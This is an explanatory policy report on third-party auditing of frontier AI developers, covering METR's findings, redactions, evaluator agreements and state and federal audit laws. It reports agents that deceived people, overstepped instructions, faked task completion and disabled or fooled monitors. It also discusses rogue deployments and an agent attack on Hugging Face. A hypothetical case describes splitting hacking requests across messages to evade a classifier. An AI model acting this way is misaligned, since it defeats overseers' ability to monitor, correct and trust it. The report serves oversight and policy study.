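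METR investigated whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to find or shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives some of the reasons. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task, or to look as if they had. The companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behavior, but agents could disable or fool the systems. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

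METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so this wasn't quite a rogue deployment, but METR had clearly been examining the right kind of risk.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval before publishing, so this was progress. METR also got four competitors to take part in the same exercise.

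To get companies to join, METR let them withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until they approved the use of their non-public information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst private reports had left, the public would have received a report on four companies with no sign that any had withdrawn. There is no evidence that this happened, and without the option perhaps only two companies would have joined. But readers can't treat the four companies in the report as a fair sample of the industry.

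METR also admits that its wish to keep good relations with the companies affected which redactions it objected to. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

If an auditor drops the weakly supported claims that are unflattering to a company but keeps the flattering ones, her report will make the company look better than the evidence does. She could still defend each removal, because careful researchers drop claims they can't support. METR doesn't say it kept weak claims that were flattering, but it does say its relationships with the companies influenced its judgment, and readers can't tell by how much.

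A customer choosing between Anthropic and Google would also want the missing comparisons, which would show whose agents had overstepped more often and whose monitoring was easier to fool. A company that does badly in an industry-wide report loses little business if nobody can tell which company it was.

METR stands by its conclusions, and it published all of these concessions itself. It said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". An auditor more worried about appearances would have left that out to make the report look better.

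### Redaction summary statements

The Frontier Risk Report opens with a redaction summary statement, in which an auditor tells readers whether removed material was important to its conclusions. METR wrote that, except where the report said otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions."

Suppose a developer wants to remove two facts from a draft report: the monitor's file-size limit and the 300 unread sessions from the earlier invented passage. The auditor reads the full draft and reaches her conclusions before the developer redacts it. She then considers whether readers of the published version could still understand her reasons. If they could, she publishes an unqualified statement. If the unread sessions were one of her main reasons for doubting the monitoring, she writes that the developer removed information important to her view of how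 staff handle alarms. Readers still don't get the number, but they know that the second redaction removed something important.

SB 53 can't provide that, because under that law the developer writes the justification for its own redactions. Providing it also requires the developer to give up very little secrecy.

However, the statement covers only what was important to the auditor's conclusions. Readers may have other questions, for example about the training details missing from the Hugging Face report. The statement is also limited to what the developer showed the auditor.

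In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgment. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR still stated without qualification that nothing important was missing. Such a statement therefore doesn't mean that almost nothing was removed.

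When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, they agreed that OpenAI could redact their public summary and that they could not independently disclose that it had done so, The Straits Times reported. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

METR has also reviewed a developer's reports about itself. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work. METR (2025) read the unredacted report and a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. It agreed with Anthropic's overall assessment and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate.

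In 2026 METR did something similar for the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI models automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence it used, including a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public one. METR also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark every point where its conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence.

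A reader who distrusts Anthropic's redactions can therefore ask whether METR reached the same view after reading the redacted passages. But in reviews like these, METR mostly critiques Anthropic's existing case, using evidence Anthropic selected, rather than assessing the risk from scratch.

Redwood Research proposes a stricter system. The company would publish a redaction policy in advance, allowing it to redact only key intellectual property that has little bearing on risk and perhaps very dangerous information. Outside groups with no conflict of interest would check each redaction against the policy. They would also say publicly whether the redactions removed key evidence, and whether each one was reasonable even if the policy allowed it. To reduce conflicts, Redwood suggests that individual reviewers might have to promise not to take money from any AI company for the next five years.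 Fewer people would probably agree to be reviewers on those terms, because their skills are worth so much to AI companies.

### Who may publish what

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

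In private negotiations, however, both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the discussions. They still wanted strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, according to one person, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that demand.

Anthropic said the Reuters report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which means some of the description may be accurate. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and lets evaluators disclose whether there were major redactions. Neither reply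 really contradicts Reuters, since a company can control much of a report by deciding what counts as confidential.

Both companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. This fear is reasonable. An evaluator who spends March at Anthropic and April at OpenAI could give away a secret without stealing a document, just by asking a question at OpenAI that only someone who had seen Anthropic's training methods would think to ask.

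METR has tried to reassure developers by publishing *How we protect confidential information* (2026), which describes six levels of confidentiality, from public information to information that only a small group inside METR can see. In August, however, METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Redwood Research guesses that the people likely to audit developers would leak less than the developers' own employees. It has no data to support this, but employees do move between the same companies, and they know much more than auditors would.

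The companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second rule seems fairly harmless if it applies to individuals. If it applied to whole organizations, METR couldn't embed at OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, and no auditor could easily compare the two. Having an employee watch is more of a problem, because other employees may not want to share bad news in front of a colleague.

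In September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as its safety staff, and use evaluators who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Admitting several groups would help with the bias from selection, because a company that must let in three of the five auditors in the earlier example can't present only the 60.

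Auditors also face pressure to preserve future access, which contracts don't mention. METR and Redwood told readers of their Hugging Face report that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their drafting, editing and redaction decisions, Reuters reported. They had changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, though they stood by the findings. Their concern is understandable, because this was the first independent investigation of such an incident, and badly embarrassing the company might have prevented others. But tone and emphasis affect what most readers take away from a report, and statements summarizing redactions don't cover changes to either.

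### The dismissals at OpenAI

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Korbak wrote that the company had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and that it had not told him what he had said wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations and had implied that he leaked intellectual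 property, which he denied. He called the official reason a pretext in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI denied this the next day. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It claimed that the breach went beyond what their letter described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It said it generally kept employment matters private and would not go into detail. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, The Wall Street Journal had reported that the company accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

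Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI hasn't published evidence of the breach, and the researchers can't easily disprove an accusation that nobody has stated in detail. The researchers might also have broken a rule while sincerely trying to do their jobs, since whether sharing information with an auditor counts as helping or leaking depends on what the company has authorized.

The dismissals could weaken audits whether or not they were justified, because auditors rely on what employees volunteer. Employees who have just seen colleagues escorted out, and don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong, will tend to answer only what the auditor asks. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three cases by publishing rules on what staff may tell an embedded auditor and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

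Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull away from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than six weeks later.

### The terms agreed since

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

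These terms come close to what Amodei promised, but so far they apply only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level |

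SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. A company has good reasons to try out a new partner before sharing secrets with it, but SecureBio now knows that its future terms will depend on what Anthropic thinks of this review. This is the dependence on future access that Bauer-Kahan described. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the conditions for moving to a higher level in advance and basing them on security and competence.

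OpenAI's agreements of November 16 give its four assessors less freedom. Apollo Research will publish two reports, covering its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, according to the terms thezvi quoted.

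A separate rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions that monitoring was off for one team during May. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence, such as a gap in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors, and a reported refusal would at least alert readers. But the engineer has to be on a list of approved contacts. If someone else approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Few people would report a problem to an auditor if the company had to be involved first.

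The other agreements vary. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than auditing. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down. A company that might buy its auditor for billions has more influence over it than a fee would give.

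Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise of "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

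OpenAI granted real access that no law required. But thezvi points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the question in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, and outsiders still have no independent answer.

### What the laws and the accord require

OpenAI could set these terms because no law sets them for it. Illinois will be the first American state to require frontier developers to have audits. California has chosen to regulate the auditors, and the White House has relied on a promise:

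| Rule | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | What must become public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from January 1, 2028 | The developer | Audit results, under rules in the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | The developer, from registered auditors once registration is compulsory | Details of the auditors, but apparently not their reports |
| White House accord | No, the companies only promised one | The developer | Nothing |

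The Illinois law also covers the auditor's access and how long the results must be kept, according to Transparency Coalition. Under the law, developers cannot forgo an audit or withdraw from one silently, as METR had to let them do. The developer still hires the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system.

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed California's two laws, which Mondaq summarizes. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or conducting an AI audit for compliance with state law without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A September 18 executive order moved the register's opening up to 2027, but Mondaq gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline. The law probably would not have covered METR's Frontier Risk Report, because METR was assessing risk rather than compliance.

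AB 1405 has fairly strict independence rules. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the developer within the past 12 months. They also may not take on an audit if any financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An ordinary fee presumably doesn't count, since that would rule out all paid audits. It is less clear whether an auditor's need for future access counts as an "other interest". If it does, very few auditors could audit the same frontier developer twice.

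The audit report must describe the auditor's scope, results and limitations, say whether the developer followed its own safety standards, and list remedies for any failings. Such an audit would address the gap in OpenAI's agreements, if OpenAI chose to have one. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years, but Mondaq mentions no duty to publish them.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the "independent verification organization". To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it knows how to assess AI risks. It must also report every year on its methods and on any funding sources that could affect its independence.

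Under the law, an audit is also "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from a model. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This gives developers a reason to volunteer for audits, but also a stronger reason to shop for a lenient auditor. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that badly designed rules could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change how employers behaved.

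Gujarat gives another reason to doubt that registration will be enough. Its environmental auditors were also licensed professionals, yet under the old system they reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit when 59 percent were. Registration can keep out unqualified auditors and allow punishment of those who are caught, but false reports in Gujarat fell when plants no longer chose or paid their auditors and the measurements were repeated as a check. California's laws, as Mondaq describes them, require none of these changes.

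The White House accord of September 29 is looser still. The signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator to test them, and an independent board committee to oversee the reports. National Law Review notes that the accord does not specify who qualifies as independent, how they should test or what they must report, and imposes no penalties. The board committee is its most useful addition, because directors, unlike an outside auditor, can order managers to fix a problem. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's statement that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, though the accord would also have allowed OpenAI to sign narrower agreements.

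Compulsory audits may also have problems. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote the CDT paper, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan fears instead that voluntary audits will become a performance to reassure the public. They could both be right. METR got considerable cooperation from companies that could have refused, but in return it let them withdraw silently and gave up some of its unflattering claims.

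In the EU, the European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, so the developer doesn't choose them. California may move in that direction. In his order, Governor Newsom asked an expert group to consider whether verification organizations should work on site at frontier developers, and whether they should independently check safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. He also asked it to consider a government-verified "kill switch" and wider incident reporting that would cover loss of control. The group's recommendations were due at the Governor's office on November 16, the day OpenAI signed its own agreements and California sued the company.

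## Dividing information among the three audiences

A developer can give the public, the government and its auditor different versions of the same information, each suited to what that audience can check, act on and keep safe. Charnock and colleagues offer a starting point for models that developers use in-house. They sort the information outsiders need into four categories (capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance) and weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing each.

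Information about capabilities includes how an in-house model relates to the models on sale, how it scores on tests of research and programming, and how much of the company's computing power it uses. Outsiders could use these facts to see how fast a company is automating its own research, but rivals could use them the same way. Information about usage includes the tasks the models do, how long they run without human direction, and how much of their work experts review. This helps outsiders estimate how far a mistake could spread before anyone noticed, though it can also reveal how the company organizes its research.

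Safety mitigations are the methods a developer uses to make a model behave safely and to detect when it doesn't. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can usually describe its safety training without exposing a weakness, while disclosing the design of a monitor may show an attacker how to avoid it. Governance covers which uses the company forbids, which employees can use the strongest models, and what happens after a warning. Knowing who has access helps outsiders judge whether a few insiders could misuse a powerful model. But a company with weak rules might cite a rival's weaker ones to argue that it needn't improve.

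Charnock and colleagues prefer to give the public the general facts in a separate report rather than in a chapter of a system card, because a company could use a model in-house for a year without releasing anything. A new report would be due after any significant change in how the company used its models, or after 90 days, whichever came first. To save work, the company could start from redacted versions of the confidential summaries it must already send to California.

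A company that balked at all this could begin with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviors does it watch for, and how would it respond to them?
- How do its in-house models' abilities differ from those of the models on sale?
- Which safeguards does it use on the in-house models?
- What share of changes to its training code does a human expert review, and how?

### Six kinds of information

The table shows one way to divide information among the three audiences. It goes well beyond what any law now requires.

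| Information | The public | Government | Auditor | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text, with thresholds and promises unredacted, before it takes effect | The same text, plus confidential security details | The same, plus internal rules and records of whether staff follow them | The auditor, every year |
| Capability scores | Scores and a general description of the tests, at release, or every 90 days for in-house models | Scores within days of a large jump | Raw results and a chance to rerun the tests, within days of a large jump | The auditor, after repeating a sample |
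| Share of computing used for AI research | An index, three months late | Actual amounts, every three months | Computing records, during each audit | The auditor, after comparing the index with the records |
| Known safeguard weakness | A general account after the repair, or after 90 days if that is sooner; the attack itself only once it no longer works | Severity and affected products, at once | The attack itself, at once | The auditor, after attacking the repaired safeguard |
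| Dangerous biological result | The conclusion and how much the model helped, at release; never the method | Full results for specialist testers, before release | Results and method, read on the developer's premises before release | Government specialists |
| Serious incident | A short notice within days; a full account after the repair | A first notice within 72 hours, then updates | Logs and staff, as soon as the inquiry starts | The auditor for the facts; the regulator if someone may have lied |

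The framework is the easiest to publish, because nobody can hold a company to a promise they can't read.

Government gets less information about the safeguard weakness than the auditor does. Officials need to know how bad the weakness is and whom to warn, but few of them need a working attack, and hackers could steal any copy. But some government specialists already work with dangerous knowledge, so showing them the full biological result adds little risk. They are also better placed than most private auditors to judge it.

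An auditor can confirm that a capability score is correct, but the test may still be a poor measure of danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The public description of the test therefore matters as much as the auditor's confirmation, because outside experts can criticize a bad test only if they know roughly what it involved.

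The share of computing is the hardest figure to get right. A three-month delay makes it less useful to a rival planning its next training run, but a rival that sees the index double will still want to catch up. Publishing it seems worthwhile anyway, because a sharp rise is one of the few early signs the public could get that AI is speeding up its own development. If companies started racing in response, officials would still have the figures and could lengthen the delay.

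### One case from discovery to publication

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on June 1. In April, it finds that the new model is much better at hacking than its previous model, and that one of the new model's safeguards has a vulnerability.

- April 6: The model completes 12 of 20 simulated break-ins, where the last model completed 3. The developer's framework sets a threshold of 10, so it has to strengthen its safeguards before release. It tells government testers and its auditor within three days. It tells the public nothing yet.
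- April 14: The developer's staff find that the classifier meant to block hacking requests misses some that a user splits across several messages. The model already on sale uses the same classifier. The auditor gets the attack itself, and officials get a description of how serious it is. Staff search the logs for customers who used the trick and find none.
- April 27: The auditor repeats the hacking test and gets 11 out of 20, close enough to confirm the jump. She then tries 100 variants of the trick on the repaired classifier, and 5 get through.
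- May 25: A second repair stops all 100 of a new set of variants. The developer privately warns other developers, whose classifiers may have the same hole.
- June 15: The developer releases the model two weeks late. Its system card gives the scores of both models and a general account of the hole and the repair. The auditor publishes a statement on what she tested, what she didn't, and whether the redactions removed anything important. Officials get the unredacted card.
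- September 13: Ninety days after release, once the other developers have fixed their classifiers, the developer publishes the trick itself.

The developer stays silent in April because thieves would learn from an announcement that it had a model worth stealing, and customers with bad intentions would learn that the current classifier had a hole. But for about six weeks, anyone who discovered the trick could use it on the model already on sale, and possible victims wouldn't know. Officials could reduce that risk by warning hospitals or banks without explaining the trick.

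The auditor can accurately state that the repaired classifier stopped 100 of 100 variants, but she can't conclude from this that the developer fixed the hole. A classifier that still missed 3 percent of variants would have about a one in twenty chance of stopping all 100.

Existing American law would require little of this. Under SB 53, the developer would have to summarize its risk assessments when it released the model, and might mention the jump in a quarterly summary of internal risks. But an unexploited vulnerability isn't a critical safety incident, so nobody would have to report it in April. The developer also wouldn't need an auditor, at least until Illinois begins requiring audits in 2028.

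The case also depends on a cooperative developer. On April 27, the company could have decided that stopping 95 of 100 variants was good enough and kept its June 1 release date. The auditor could have described the leak in her statement, but she couldn't have stopped the release.

### Connecting the routes

An auditor in that position needs a way to reach someone with more power, such as the company's board. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summarized or redacted audit report and giving the full version to the company's executives, its board and, in some cases, regulators.

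The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create national rules for frontier developers, goes further. The Commerce Department would license auditors for the largest developers. At least every six months, the auditor would send a report to a Commerce official and the developer at the same time, so the company couldn't persuade the auditor to soften it first. The company would have 14 days to tell the auditor how it planned to fix any problems, and the auditor would have another seven to say whether the plan was good enough. An auditor who decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then restrict or suspend the model. A leaky classifier might not meet that test, but an official would still learn about it from the auditor's report.

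Delivering an auditor's findings to the company and the government at the same time has drawbacks. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors, and under the bill an official might read an error before the company could correct it. Employees may also say less to an auditor who reports to the government. Charnock and colleagues note that developers can be more open with reviewers who promise to keep a review confidential. Simultaneous delivery still seems the better rule for serious findings, since an auditor who can report a danger only to the company has no recourse if the company ignores her.

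Auditors can also make public claims more believable, as long as they say exactly what they checked. A customer who reads "An auditor repeated this test in April and got 11 out of 20" knows which number to trust and how old it is, whereas she learns almost nothing from "independently audited."

Regulators can turn confidential reports into public totals. Cal OES will start doing this for incidents in 2027, and under the FRONTIER Act a federal official would do it from 2028. Totals don't protect confidentiality well when only a few companies report. If three developers report a total of 60 incidents, the one that reported 50 knows that its two rivals reported 10 between them. The public still can't tell which of the three is having the most trouble. Totals are better for showing trends. If the count rose from 60 to 240 in a year, a legislator could call a hearing without knowing which companies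 reported the incidents.

Confidential facts can also become public later, either when the danger has passed or after a fixed period. If disclosure depended only on a flaw being fixed, a developer that was slow to fix it could keep it secret for longer. A fixed period avoids this but could expose people to an attack that still works. A sensible compromise would be to publish a general account by the deadline, even if the flaw has not been fixed, and let a regulator, rather than the developer, decide whether to keep the details secret for longer. The public should be told about each extension.

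The FRONTIER Act has no such deadline for confidential releases. A developer that supplied a model under confidentiality rules for security reasons could send its report to the Commerce official and delay publishing it until the model was released without those rules. A model that only ever went to intelligence agencies might never get a public report.

### When everyone relies on someone else

Suppose the auditor's contract in the hacking case had covered the test but not the classifier, and she says so in her statement. A busy official sees that an independent auditor has reviewed the model and closes the file. Customers see that the government has the full report and hasn't objected. Each of them has behaved fairly reasonably, but nobody outside the company has tested the classifier.

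Readers could make the same mistake about the Hugging Face investigation, which didn't cover OpenAI's repairs.

Adding checkers helps little if they rely on each other to do the work. Suppose an auditor, an official and an outside researcher each have a 60 percent chance of catching a false claim, and work independently. All three will miss it about 6 times in 100. If two of them leave the work to the third, the claim will get through 40 times in 100. If all three look, but each makes less effort because the others are looking, each one's chance of catching it might fall to 30 percent. They would then all miss it about 34 times in 100, which is only slightly better than one careful person.

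A developer could reduce this problem by stating who checked each main claim in a system card, how and when. "Nobody" should be an acceptable answer to the first question. In the hacking case, the auditor checked the score and the repair, but only the company's staff searched the logs for customers who had used the trick. The system card should say that nobody outside the company had confirmed the search. An official with the power to demand records would then know which claims to check first.

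Someone should check the auditors too. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. It could withdraw accreditation from auditors that did poor work, and its standards would need government approval.

### Employees as a check

Employees may know that a claim is false when the public, the government and the auditor have all missed it. An engineer might learn that the published score left out several bad runs, that the summary for Cal OES played down a risk, or that managers withheld some logs from the auditor. Each of these would be hard to discover from outside the company.

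California relies heavily on whistleblowers to enforce SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips, and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Legislature seems to have expected employees to play a large part, since the law's findings call whistleblower protections one of the "key instruments to increase transparency".

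SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against certain employees, or using a contract to silence them, when they report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague who is also covered and has authority to deal with the problem.

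Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster and notices that logs are missing might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reported what she reasonably believed was a violation of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law.

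Auditors and journalists aren't on SB 53's list of protected recipients. An employee who told METR about a danger could not rely on the clause, even if METR was working inside her company. Employees at every developer have had a reason to care about this gap since OpenAI dismissed the main contact for its outside investigators. A legislature could close it by protecting what employees tell an auditor the company has let in, while still letting the company punish anyone who passes secrets to a rival.

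The EU's protections cover more people. The AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, and the directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes public, for example after officials fail to act on their report.

A federal law may have no equivalent. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the FRONTIER Act's two lead sponsors released a broader draft in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, which included whistleblower protections. The later FRONTIER Act dropped them. None of the nine sections in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) deals with whistleblowers. The bill would give auditors a right to speak to a developer's staff without giving the staff any new protection for what they said.

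### Who decides what stays secret

Under SB 53, the developer decides what to remove before publishing, and officials see the removed text only if they obtain it later. In their Carnegie study, Ziosi and her co-authors defend the law's general approach because a legislature that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. Government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims.

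Verification is the weak point. The study says the approach empowers government to verify disclosures, but ARI's criticism is closer to how the law works in practice, because Cal OES can't demand logs and nobody has to review redactions. Companies also control much of the evidence that is supposed to guide later laws. If they tend to withhold whatever makes them look worst, the evidence legislators see will make AI look safer than it is.

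Ziosi and her co-authors think SB 53 needs further work. They want California to improve evaluation and incident reporting and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also warn that early choices, such as how much detail to expect in a safety framework, will shape the system for years. If a developer files a vague framework in 2026 and nobody objects, it has little reason to file a better one in 2027.

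#### The FRONTIER Act

The bill would still let the developer decide first what to redact, but whenever it redacted a public document required by the transparency section, it would have to send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought the redactions in an auditor's assessment report were too broad, the Under Secretary would have to review them within 30 days. In the earlier example, where a developer blacked out both its monitor's file-size limit and the 300 flagged sessions its staff never read, the Under Secretary could accept the first redaction and reject the second.

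Fines could reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that left an unjustified redaction in an assessment report for 60 days could owe up to $60 million. SB 53 has the same cap per violation but no provision that counts each day separately.

The audit rules depend on a company's size over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Audit |
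|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly, on whether it follows its framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also an ongoing assessment of whether its framework and safeguards are good enough |

The ongoing assessment would fix a serious gap, because a company can fully comply with a weak framework. But the bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent auditors could easily disagree.

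The bill would also require a report when someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have required a report.

Developers could also redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms". That wording could cover a monitor's blind spot, but also nearly anything else a company does about safety. A smaller problem is that, in the text's rules for yearly audits, one clause gives officials only the redacted report, while another seems to entitle the Under Secretary to the full version.

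A larger worry is that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who reviews redactions. The Secretary serves in an administration that has refused to publish its own framework for reviewing AI models. State attorneys general could challenge a redaction, but the Under Secretary would rule on the challenge. A court or an independent board would be a better judge when the withheld fact would embarrass both the government and the company.

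The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that it is a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, the day they introduced it. On November 19, Trahan outlined her change to preserve state laws that are more protective. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January, it will die and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. President Trump could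 still veto the bill.

Another Broadband Breakfast article asks who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". This is especially hard to answer when the laws differ on secrecy. If California allowed fewer redactions than the federal law, the public would get more information but attackers might too, so both sides could plausibly claim that their law was the more protective one.

#### The AI 2040 plan

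A more radical approach is to decide what stays secret before anyone has a particular fact to hide. The AI 2040 plan, a proposal for managing the development of much more capable AI, compares several ways of handling research under an imagined deal in which the United States and China limit AI development and check each other's compliance.

Under the option it favors, total research transparency, anyone could read nearly all the code, experiments and AI reasoning from every frontier project. Model weights, internal activations, some training data and some technical settings would stay secret. Companies and officials wouldn't choose which findings to release, because anyone could request anything in the open part of the records. People could also buy computing time to run their own experiments on the latest models.

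Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded area with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors would write reports, and the public might see redacted versions that both sides had approved. The researchers could go home, and model weights could be moved out to the data centers that serve customers.

The main argument for full openness is that it would improve regulation. Officials who see secret research need experts to explain it, and the people who understand it best usually work for the companies being regulated. If the research were public, independent scientists could find flaws in a company's argument that its model was safe. Companies would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm if their rivals could copy it immediately. Openness would make it harder for a company or government to train a model with a hidden loyalty, because outsiders could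 examine how the model was trained.

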